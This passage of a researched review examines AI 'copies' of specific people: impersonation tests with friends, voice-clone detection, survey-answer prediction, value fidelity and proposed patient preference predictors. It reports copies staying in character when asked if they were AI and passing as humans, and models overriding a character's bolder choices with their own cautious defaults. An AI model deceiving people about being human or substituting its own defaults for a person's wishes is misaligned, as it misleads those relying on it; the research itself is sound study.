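The copy of the author had his style but overdid it. One friend noticed that it had said "Yo bruh" three times in the same format, and another noticed that it wrote "let's gooooo" early in the chat, when the author tends to use it at the end. It was also too placid. A friend who called it incompetent got no reaction and said the author "would've pushed back". When the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been for a bachelor party, the copy missed the reference. The prompt may partly explain this, since it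 included an instruction to stay on topic.

The copy passed as a person more often than it passed as the author. Only six of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, so at least seven of the 13 who correctly chose the author must have taken the copy for a human impostor.

In IMPersona, judges consistently caught the copy when they asked about the present, such as where their friend was just then or what he had thought of the recent Super Bowl halftime show. This was the most reliable method because the models had no information on anything after their training. Asking outright whether it was an AI didn't work, because the models stayed in character, and well-known tricks for exposing chatbots did little better. A copy that can search the web could now describe the halftime show, and one with access to the person's calendar might give a believable answer about where he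 is.

### Whether listeners can spot a cloned voice

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested separately whether listeners could tell who was speaking and whether the voice was human, using clones of 220 people made with ElevenLabs' instant cloning product. One group of listeners, who did not know that some clips were synthetic, heard pairs of short clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener heard one person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of the same person and 11% for clips of two different people with similar voices.

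A second group heard single clips and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly labelled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found even less difference between clones and real voices. Listeners called clones human 58% of the time and real voices human 62% of the time. In a second experiment, which also included synthetic voices not modelled on anyone, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings and avoided real clips with hesitations, which probably made the task harder. In Barrington and colleagues' study, the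 six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real and contained mouth clicks and "ums".

Good clones also made listeners doubt real voices. When Lavan and colleagues mixed real voices with only the less convincing synthetic ones, listeners accepted 81% of the real voices as human. When they mixed the same real voices with clones, this fell to 62%. A person whose colleagues know she has a clone may likewise struggle to prove that she is the one on the phone.

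Practice may not help people much in detecting synthetic voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but didn't make the listeners better at identifying it. Someone who is good at spotting synthetic faces isn't necessarily good at spotting synthetic voices, according to *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*.

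The listeners in Barrington and colleagues' and Lavan and colleagues' experiments did not know the speakers, so the results are weak evidence of whether a wife could tell a clone of her husband's voice from the real one. She might notice flaws that a stranger would miss, because she has heard him tired, angry and ill. But she might also miss them if his name comes up on her phone and she expects to hear him. Lavan and colleagues mention earlier work in which listeners who knew a voice rated its clone favourably only to the extent that it resembled the real one. This suggests that they notice when a clone sounds less like the real voice, but not that they would realise it was a clone.

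### What a pass proves

A copy can pass one of these tests without saying what its original would say, because the judge only has to mistake one for the other. A friend who spends ten minutes discussing how to rescue an elephant has many chances to notice an odd emoji but few to notice a wrong opinion. Judges also can't check an answer they don't already know. Guo and colleagues asked three copies of their volunteer, all using that person's messages, what films and television they liked. One named mysteries and science fiction, another action and fantasy, and the third mostly science fiction. Any of these answers would sound reasonable to someone who had never discussed films with the volunteer.

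A copy can fool experts and still be wrong about what the person thinks. For two of the ten questions put to Dennett, the specialists chose one of the model's answers more often than his own, but other answers from the same model misstated his views. Conversely, people might recognize a copy of an engineer within a minute because it is too cheerful, even if it raises every objection to a piece of code that she would have raised.

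## How well copies predict a person's answers

Answer fidelity is how closely a copy's answers and choices match those of the specific person it stands in for, not just those of an average person. To measure it, researchers ask the person and the copy the same questions, keep the person's answers out of the copy's prompt, and compare the two sets of answers.

People don't always answer the same question the same way twice. Someone who rates her trust in the press at 4 out of 7 today may choose 3 two weeks later without having changed her mind. Researchers therefore judge a copy's accuracy against the person's test-retest consistency, which is how often she repeats her earlier answers when asked the same questions again. If she repeats only 80% of them, a copy shouldn't be expected to match them all.

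A very good copy could predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do, so test-retest consistency is not an upper limit on accuracy. For example, if someone would say yes to a question on four days out of five, their answers on two different days match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a copy that always says yes matches them 80% of the time.

### The Stanford study of 1,052 people

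The most quoted figure for answer fidelity, 85%, comes from the first version of the study by Park and colleagues, who built copies of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. Stanford HAI's May 2025 policy brief, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, reports that the copies matched people's survey answers "85% as accurately as participants replicate their own answers" two weeks later. The figure is the copy's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of her answers, a copy that scores 85% gets 68% of the questions right.

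The researchers have since revised the paper. In an intermediate revision, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the ratio was 83% for copies built from interviews and 86% for copies built from both interviews and surveys. The latest version, available in November 2026, has a new title, runs the copies on the model Claude Opus 5.5 and gives plain hit rates. These hit rates cover 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The ratios in the last column of this table are the hit rates divided by the retest figure.

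| Basis of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Share of retest consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Copy given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Copy given survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Copy given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Copy given both | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. Always giving the most common answer requires no knowledge of the person, yet it reaches 75% of retest consistency. Copies with only demographic facts barely improve on it. Copies with both kinds of record reach 92%, covering about two thirds of the distance between the baseline and people's own consistency. That is a real achievement, and the two-thirds figure describes it better than 92% because it leaves out what the baseline already reaches.

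The gain seems to come almost entirely from what people said in the interviews rather than how they said it. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. When they instead removed a random 80% of each transcript, it was still 67.1%. Some of the accuracy comes from careful reading of the transcripts. Participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews, although the researchers had removed survey questions that duplicated the interview's. For about four in ten, the interviews contained something the model could reason from. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

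Richer records also improved predictions of personality scores. On a five-point scale, copies given demographic facts were off by 0.65 on average, the same as predicting the sample's average for everyone. Copies given both kinds of record were off by 0.47, and participants' own scores differed by 0.30 when they retook the test. But the records didn't help predict choices in five economic games, in which participants divided or risked real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the best-informed copies and 0.28 for predicting the average, while participants' own choices differed by 0.21 two weeks later.

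Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after they had designed the study and collected its data. The research team hasn't released the interviews, so outsiders can't rebuild the copies.

### Why high accuracy can mislead

Many survey questions have ordered answers, and researchers often give partial credit for a near miss:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between prediction and answer) ÷ (range of the scale)

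Suppose three people answer 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, which has a range of 6. A program that predicts 4 for everyone is off by 1, 0 and 1, or two thirds of a point on average. Its accuracy is 1 − (2/3 ÷ 6) = 0.889. The program gets this high score without distinguishing between the three people.

A second program predicts 4, 5 and 6. It puts the three people in the right order with the right gaps between them, but its accuracy is only 0.833 because each prediction is one point too high. A third program predicts 5, 4 and 3, which reverses the order, and still scores 0.778.

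These programs differ in correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. The second program's predictions have a correlation of 1 with the real answers, and the third program's have a correlation of −1. The first program's correlation is undefined because its predictions never vary.

*Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes Twin-2K-500, a public data set of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions. The last round repeated 88 questions to measure how consistently people answered. On a measure that gives partial credit, copies built from the other answers scored 71.72%, the people themselves scored 81.72%, and random answers scored 59.17%. The copies therefore reached 88% of people's own consistency, slightly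 above the well-known 85% figure, but random answers reached 72% by the same calculation.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reconstructed this test and added a simpler prediction for comparison. They predicted that each participant would answer each question with the average of the other participants' answers. By the usual measure, this prediction reached 92.6% of retest consistency, while copies given hundreds of the person's own answers reached 89.0%. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 52 empirical papers that apply such simulations. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six reported a comparison with the average answer.

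### The Columbia mega-study

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the people in Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies and gave the participants' copies the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a misleading article or apply for a particular job. The main copies ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and each had about 128,000 characters of the person's earlier answers in its prompt.

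| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The first two accuracies are statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.37), so hundreds of answers added no detectable accuracy beyond 14 facts such as age, income and party. The full record did improve the correlations somewhat. Peng and colleagues calculated a correlation across people for each outcome and averaged the results, which measures whether people who scored higher than others had copies that also scored higher. An average of 0.20 means this happened only slightly more often than it would by chance.

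Correlation can improve much more than accuracy, as it did for ratings of how much people felt they lacked control. When the copies were given the full record instead of demographic facts, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The copies became much better at identifying who felt less in control than others, but their predictions were hardly any closer to the number each person chose.

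A study can also report a high correlation by calculating it across one person's answers to many questions. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found medium to large correlations when they compared each person's whole set of answers with the copy's. When they instead correlated answers to one question at a time across people, most correlations were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would give. Correlations across a person's whole set of answers can be high just because nearly everyone, copies included, rates honesty above cruelty.

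### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways the copies misrepresented people. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning the copies differed too little from one another. The copies' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Toubia and colleagues found an extreme case in which people were divided between two lotteries, but every copy chose the one with lower risk and lower reward.

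The second is stereotyping. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of a copy of a woman that may answer as an average woman would. Peng and colleagues found that copies with the full record were closer to copies with only demographic facts (an average distance of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the people themselves (0.25). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two prompts to the same model share that model's tendencies, and people's answers include random variation that even a perfect copy would miss. The two kinds of copy were also equally accurate, which is better evidence of stereotyping.

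Representation bias, the third distortion, means that copies match some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views. A company that tested copies of its managers could therefore overestimate how well copies of its cleaners would predict the cleaners' answers.

The fourth is ideological bias. The copies accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than their originals did, and they found targeted online advertising less intrusive. They were also more likely to believe that people are fair and can be trusted. Toubia and colleagues saw a similar shift on immigration: about 45% of people supported more deportations of those in the country illegally, compared with 26% of copies.

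The last distortion is hyper-rationality. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of Toubia and colleagues' copies correctly answered 54, compared with about 10% of people. Another question described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of copies did. One cause may be post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites research on the Psych-201 benchmark in which post-training made models from several families behave less like people.

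Copies reproduce some human errors, especially famous ones. Peng and colleagues tested for the tendency to stay with a preselected option. Copies showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a new version. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment, so the effect there reveals little about the person being imitated.

Park and colleagues later checked their own copies for these distortions, with more encouraging results. Copies with interviews and surveys matched their originals on 73% of answers and matched a generic simulation, given no information about the person, on 64%. Copies with only demographic facts matched their originals on 61% and the generic simulation on 75%. The better-informed copies also agreed more with the person than with a demographic stereotype, had almost no partisan lean, and showed gaps by education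 and income no larger than those in people's own consistency. Hyper-rationality was the only distortion that did not improve. These results may differ from Peng and colleagues' because of the newer model, the interviews or the questions. General Social Survey questions are close to what the copies had read about each person, while many of the Columbia studies asked about matters far from anything in the record.

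### Signal that the copies miss

A low correlation has two possible explanations. The copy may be missing something stable about the person, or the person's answers may be partly random, in which case no copy could predict them well. Ahn and colleagues separated the two with the questions that Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They divided each answer into parts:

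answer = average answer + person signal + question-specific signal + noise

Suppose people rate working from home at 60 out of 100 on average, and Maya rates it at 84, which is 24 points above average. If she usually gives ratings 5 points higher than other people do, 5 of the 24 points are person signal. Another 15 might reflect a lasting preference for working from home, which is question-specific signal. The remaining 4 are noise that would change if someone asked her again.

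Noise cannot explain most of the failure. Across 49 questions, it made up 38.8% of the variance (the average squared size) of people's deviations from the average. The other 61.2% was stable signal, with 54.8 percentage points from the question-specific part and 6.4 from the person signal. Since noise is unpredictable, no prediction could explain more than 61.2% of the variance.

The copies explained 5.28% of the variance. By comparison, people's two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.612 after Ahn and colleagues subtracted the averages, so an earlier answer alone explains about 37% (0.612²). This is less than 61.2% because the earlier answer also contains noise. The copies recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the much larger question-specific signal. A copy of Maya might pick up that she gives high ratings but miss that she is unusually fond of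 working from home.

Fine-tuning reduced the question-specific signal that the copies recovered in both of the data sets where Ahn and colleagues could test it. The signal fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance in the Columbia data, and from 5.67 to 0.52 in Twin-2K-500. These models had learned from many participants' survey answers, unlike the copies that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on one person's messages. In the Columbia data, the spread of the copies' answers grew from 63% to 93% of the spread of people's answers. The fine-tuned copies therefore differed from one another almost as much as people do, but their differences corresponded less to those between their originals, which a developer who checked only for variety would have missed.

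Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model did better, matching 75.2% of people's answers to the General Social Survey. It had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, so its advantage may not carry over to new ones. In another data set, Ahn and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of the variance in studies it had trained on and 0.73% in studies it had not.

Ahn and colleagues also tried ridge regression, a simpler method, on the same records. It predicts a number from a weighted sum of many inputs and keeps the weights small. It explained 15.35% of the variance in Twin-2K-500, against the copies' 5.28%, and 9.00% in the Columbia data, against 4.44%. But for each question, the regression learned from other participants' answers to it, which the copies did not have. The comparison shows that the records contain more information about people than the copies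 used, but not that any method could extract as much for a question nobody has answered yet.

### The case for copies

The copies' predictions contain information about the specific person. When Ahn and colleagues matched each person with predictions from someone else's copy, the variance explained in the Columbia data fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. The variance explained also rose with the amount of information the copy had about the person, from 0.10% with none to 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record. Peng and colleagues found a positive correlation between the copies' answers and the people's answers for 157 of their 164 outcomes.

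Copies can also predict answers to questions that nobody has answered yet, when there is no average answer that could outperform them. Peng and colleagues compared their copies with XGBoost, a common machine-learning method that must first learn from other people's answers to the question. XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people before it could rank the rest as well as the copies did without any. Even with 650 people's answers, the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. Some of the copies' weakness must therefore come from the records, which may not contain the information needed to predict whether a particular person would share a particular article.

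Performance depends heavily on the question. Ahn and colleagues' copies recovered signal amounting to 13.4% of the variance for ten questions on support for policies, but 0.4% for 29 questions on other subjects, although people's answers to both sets contained about as much stable signal. Zhang and Ma found that copies predicted personality scores nearly as well from a selection of relevant answers as from the full record. A copy built from a manager's budget decisions may therefore predict her next budget reasonably well but be no help in predicting whether she would approve a sabbatical.

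Better models may also help. Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and none of the studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Park and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 5.5 are the best reason to expect improvement, but newer models have not reliably done better. Peng and colleagues got their best correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, and neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro improved on it. Zhang and Ma's copies scored between 67.8% and 72.0% on the Twin-2K-500 questions across six models, about the same as Toubia and colleagues' original copies. However, one newer model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of 16 well-known biases in human judgment, while the others reproduced between five and seven.

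### Usefulness for research

People disagree about copies partly because researchers and deployers need different things from them. A researcher who wants to know whether a new label would raise sales can use copies that are wrong about every individual, as long as the errors cancel out across the group. An employee who consults a copy of her manager needs that particular copy to answer as the manager would.

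In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) propose a test for research use called statistical substitutability, which measures how far copies' predictions can reduce the number of human answers a study needs while keeping its conclusions valid. A researcher would survey some people, use their answers to correct the copies' average error, and add predictions for people not surveyed. The resulting estimate must be at least as precise as one from surveying the full sample.

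Copies' predictions can make an experiment's estimate more precise, by an amount that depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and their copies' answers within each group of the experiment. At best, the predictions reduce the estimate's variance (its random error, squared) by a fraction ρ², so a correlation of 0.10 reduces it by at most 1%. Across 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, the median correlation was 0.028.

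One of these experiments tests framing, the tendency to take more risk when a choice is about losses than when it is about gains. The average effect matched fairly well, at 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among copies. But the correlation between people's answers and their copies' within each group was 0.003, so the copies barely predicted which people were more inclined to take the risk. In an experiment on a bias called proportion dominance, the copies had the highest correlation of the 12, at 0.26, but their average effect was in the wrong direction. Even that correlation would add only as much precision as about 7% more participants. At the experiments' actual sizes, the copies could not make up for losing a tenth of the participants in any of the 12.

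In a separate test on American partisans' views of each other, newer models came closer to the average human results but weren't always better at telling individuals apart. From GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, the average error fell by about half, but the correlation rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. Between two versions of Qwen, both the error and the correlation fell slightly.

Copies can also substitute well for people in a study without accurately predicting any one person's answers. If every copy rates a product two points higher than its human counterpart does, the two sets of ratings correlate perfectly, and a small human sample is enough to correct the error. The copies would be very useful to the researcher, but anyone who consulted just one would get the wrong rating.

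Psychologists also require a copy's score to mean the same thing as a person's score, which Zhang and Ma call psychometric comparability. An openness score, for example, combines answers about art, ideas and imagination, which are related in a characteristic way. Zhang and Ma's copies often grouped personality questions much as people do, but the contribution of individual questions differed, in some tests for more than half of the questions. An employer who compared a candidate's openness score with one from an employee's copy could therefore be comparing two different things.

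All these studies measure answers to questionnaires and set tasks, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes as a deliberately narrow part of what it takes to resemble a specific person. They also average over hundreds of people, so a deployer with a single copy can't tell from their results how accurate that copy is. A more useful test would use questions that the person answers differently from most people, and answers the same way when asked again. The deployer could put these questions to the copy and to the same model with no information about the person. If Allaire's copy says that stablecoins are useful, that doesn't show the copy is accurate, because any model would guess that the head of a stablecoin company thinks so.

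## Whether a copy shares the person's values and judgment

Value fidelity is how closely a copy weighs considerations the way its original does, including in situations not covered by the records it was built from. A copy of Maya has some answer fidelity if it knows that she likes working from home. A harder test is whether it would give up a day at home to help a new colleague, as she would. Nobody may have asked her about that choice, so the copy has to infer how much working from home and helping colleagues each matter to her.

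A copy could be built to match what a person would say, what they would choose or what they would endorse on reflection, and these can differ. Take Helen, a manager who is habitually harsh and regrets it. She says that everyone is allowed one mistake. But when an analyst sends a client the wrong figures, she takes him off the account within the hour. By the weekend, she wishes she had kept him on and gone through the error with him. In her place, a copy that matched what she says would have reassured the analyst, one that matched what she chooses would have removed him, and one that matched what she endorses would have kept him on.

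Whether a copy should do what Helen would actually do or what she would endorse depends on its use. An analyst preparing for a difficult meeting with her needs to know what she will actually do. If Helen lets the copy handle staffing while she is away, she would presumably want it to make decisions she won't regret. That is difficult to learn from her sent mail, which may contain hundreds of curt decisions and two apologies, because a model fine-tuned on it will learn the curtness. A deployer who wants a milder Helen can also easily abuse the endorsement standard by claiming that she would approve of his version, and only Helen can really contradict him.

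### Copies that meet strangers

*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a copy's conversation separately from its judgment. The researchers used an archive of video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. They set aside 355 calls between 710 people and built a copy of each person from that person's other calls. Each copy was an open model prompted with a description of the person, including age, education, personality scores and three excerpts of the person's speech. The copies of each pair talked four times, and after each conversation both copies rated how much they liked each other.

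The copies' average rating for a pair correlated at 0.277 with the real pair's average. When the same model was given the real call instead, the correlation was 0.321, a difference within the margin of error, so the simulated meetings kept most of what the model could learn from the real ones. When the researchers swapped in a simulated meeting between two other people's copies, the correlation disappeared (−0.038), which shows that the prediction depended on the conversation. Neither 0.277 nor 0.321 is high, and a statistical model that used only questionnaires and the ratings each person had given and received in other calls reached 0.330.

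Ye and colleagues then tried to make the copies sound more like their originals by fine-tuning the model on people's speech, steering each copy with a personal vector, or both. In the test they had planned in advance, copies with both changes did slightly worse than plain ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. In a follow-up with longer conversations, the correlation fell clearly, from 0.277 to 0.094. Fine-tuned copies repeated whole sentences in about 70% of calls, which the real speakers never did. Copies with steering alone typically spoke 18 words at a time, compared with four for real people.

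The experiment shows that two common ways of adding a personal style can damage a conversation without improving the copy's judgment. It leaves open whether a faithful imitation of someone's speech would harm that judgment. The personal vectors predicted people's real speech no better than using no vector, so it is doubtful that steering made the copies more like their originals.

A pair's average rating can also hide errors about individuals. If Ana rates Ben 7 and Ben rates Ana 5, copies that give 5 and 7 get the average right but both individual ratings wrong. Among pairs whose ratings differed, the copies identified who liked the other more only 53–54% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. They did badly even when they read the transcript of the real call, so poor imitation of how people speak can't explain the result. The copies failed to judge how much each person would like what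 had happened in the call.

Telling a copy how its original usually rates people improved only the overall level of its ratings. Without that information, copies gave strangers about 4.4 on average, while people gave 6.0. With it, the copies' average rose to 5.7, but they relied too heavily on the number they were given. When the researchers gave copies someone else's average, the correlation between the copies' ratings and their originals' ratings fell to almost zero.

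Ye and colleagues got better results by training a separate step to make the judgment, which they call learned appraisal. After a call, they asked each copy seven questions, such as whether it would talk to the partner again. They then fitted a small regression on 574 other real calls to predict a rating from those answers, the person's questionnaire and the person's past ratings. For simulated meetings, the correlation with a pair's real liking rose to 0.378. In a stricter comparison, this method beat the statistical model by 0.059, with a margin of error that barely excluded zero, and most of the gain depended on the copies' answers.

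The regression also identified who liked whom more in about 61% of pairs, but it did equally well without the copies' answers. It had captured how generously each person rates others, not whom that person likes. Ye and colleagues had only one to three past ratings per person, which is very little evidence of someone's taste. Simulating the conversation can also be hard. In a pilot on negotiations, the model's ratings correlated with people's real liking at 0.523 when based on real negotiations, but at only 0.159 when based on simulated ones.

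### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

An unconscious patient cannot overrule a copy, as Helen can when she returns from her holiday. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Tube feeding keeps her alive. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

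When a patient can't make a medical decision, doctors in many countries ask relatives for a substituted judgment, meaning what the patient would decide if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer.

Relatives are only moderately good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates predicted their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. They were no more accurate if the patient had chosen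 them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with those of a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that any patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were easier than most, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates, who knew the patient, were right 78.4% of the time.

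Relatives also overestimate what they know. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues surveyed Swiss couples aged 50 and over in *I Wish I Knew* (2025). More than 80% of respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well, but 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation.

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. This would be a language model fine-tuned on the patient's emails, posts, health records and, ideally, answers to questions about treatment. Relatives and doctors could then ask it what she would want. The argument for it has four premises and a conclusion:

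1. Others should make the decision that the patient would have made.
2. Relatives often misjudge what that decision would be, and having to make it distresses them.
3. A rule based on similar people may be as accurate, but it relies on facts such as age and sex, not on the patient's own values.
4. A model fine-tuned on the patient's own records could be more accurate and would reflect her values.
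5. Researchers should therefore develop such a model to help relatives and doctors decide.

Some surrogates reject the idea that they should decide as the patient would have. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported using preference predictors, and the other five said they would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

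Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, object that a correct prediction doesn't by itself respect a patient's autonomy. In their view, whoever decides must also understand the patient's reasons, and only another autonomous agent can fully respect them. Earp and colleagues had already answered a similar objection from earlier critics, arguing that it holds the model to a higher standard than relatives. If a husband correctly reports that his wife would refuse a treatment but can't explain why, doctors don't ignore him. Their argument seems right about the value of the information, but a husband can also take responsibility for the decision, which a model can't. Earp and colleagues would leave the decision with people for this reason, while Starke and Jox doubt that relatives would dare to overrule a predictor known to be more accurate than they are.

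The claim that a P4 would reflect the patient's values has drawn the most detailed criticism. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a P4 is unnecessary if the patient's records contain evidence of what she would want, and unhelpful if they don't. Suppose Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. If she recently messaged a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than paralysis, her family should read that message themselves, with its date and context. If her records contain nothing relevant, the model will still answer, using patterns in its general training data. It may answer in Alice's voice, leading her family to mistake a guess about the population for her own wish.

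In Marchegiani's third and most realistic case, Alice belonged for years to a church that regards withdrawing life support as a sin, and she often repeated its teaching. Recently she has confided doubts to a friend, while still telling her family what they expect to hear. A P4 fine-tuned on all her messages will probably favour the view that appears most often. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that shows the family Alice's statements on both sides, word for word, with dates and sources. She concedes that this would expose more of Alice's and her friends' private lives than a P4 would.

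Her dilemma leaves out relevant indirect evidence. Park and colleagues' copies, for instance, correctly predicted many survey answers that participants had never directly stated in their interviews. A model might likewise combine fifty remarks about independence, pain and family, none of which would settle the matter alone. That is a reason to have the model cite the remarks it relies on. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a P4 could do this. For instance, it could point to an email in which the patient, writing to a man whose father could not communicate after a stroke, said he would never want to be kept alive like that. The family could then check the email, much as they would with Marchegiani's tool.

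Different versions of a P4 may also make different predictions. Sharadin asks how doctors could choose between models built from different records or by different methods. In S's case, a model trained on her emails might support her husband's position, while one trained on her public posts might support her parents' position.

### Tests of the medical predictors

It is still unclear whether a P4 would be more accurate than relatives. When Earp and colleagues replied to their critics in April 2026, nobody had completed and formally tested the language model they propose. They write that accuracy on the order of the 85% reported in the first version of Park and colleagues' study would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but that figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. The surrogates' 68% is a simple share of correct predictions. By that measure, the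 interview-based copies scored about 69%, on survey questions that had little to do with medicine.

The closest thing to a test comes from two of the critics, Starke and Jox. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they and their colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation. They trained one model on demographic data, another on data that a health record would probably contain, and a third on more information about the individual's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. However, 63.3% of the people in Meier and colleagues' sample, which came from the same survey, wanted resuscitation. Predicting "yes" for everyone would be right about 63% of the time, so the best model may have added only about seven percentage points. The models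 were also ordinary statistical predictors, so their results don't show how well a fine-tuned copy would do.

Language models have produced mixed results on medical choices. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues report in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that earlier work predicted average patient choices with about 70% accuracy but left open whether models can capture differences between individuals. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models reliably simulated some stages of people's moral reasoning about healthcare but systematically differed from people on the consequential decisions. This pattern is discouraging for a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) because a family would see plausible reasoning and then a decision the patient might not have made.

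A patient's preferences can also change as she thinks about a concrete case. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people worked through five medical scenarios to train an agent that would decide for them if they lost capacity. Nine revised at least one preference along the way. Lifestyle preferences stayed stable, while goals of care and trade-offs involving pain and cost changed more. A P4 built before the exercise would have learned at least one outdated preference for most of these people.

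The proposal also shifts between predicting what a patient would choose and predicting what the patient would endorse. The case for substituted judgment is usually about choice, but in their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Schwan, that a P4 should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values. If a morbid fear of needles would have made a man refuse an intravenous drug, they don't think doctors should withhold it once he is unconscious. The available tests, however, compare predictions with what healthy people say about imagined situations. A predictor could do well on these tests and still get the needle case wrong, because the man might have said he would refuse the drug.

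### When the model's own values show through

A general-purpose model has tendencies before anyone gives it a person's records. These have appeared in copies' survey answers, which leaned politically in directions the people they copied did not, and in the low ratings that Ye and colleagues' copies gave to strangers. Such tendencies probably matter most where the person's records don't cover a question, because nothing else determines the answer.

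In *PrivacySIM* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.4 to predict a user's attitudes to sharing health information without telling it anything about the user. A summary of the model's reasoning shows that its approach was to "simulate a generic person with moderate privacy attitudes". This is a sensible guess about a stranger, but it would be a problem in a copy of a specific person. If she held extreme views on a subject she had never written about, the copy would express moderate ones, and her colleagues would have no sign that the answer was a guess. Even agents with no assigned persona act on default values from their training, according to *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026).

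A model's tendencies can also override information it has about a person. *ANIMASK* (2026) examines models that play characters with detailed profiles in simulated stories. On three choices in four, the character would have accepted the model's default action. On one choice in six, the character would have pressed ahead, but the model kept to its more cautious default. That would be about two thirds of the choices where character and model differed. These characters were invented, and a real person's records might influence a model more. But the result suggests that a copy of a cautious manager could look accurate just because the model is cautious by default, while a copy of a bold manager would be too cautious.

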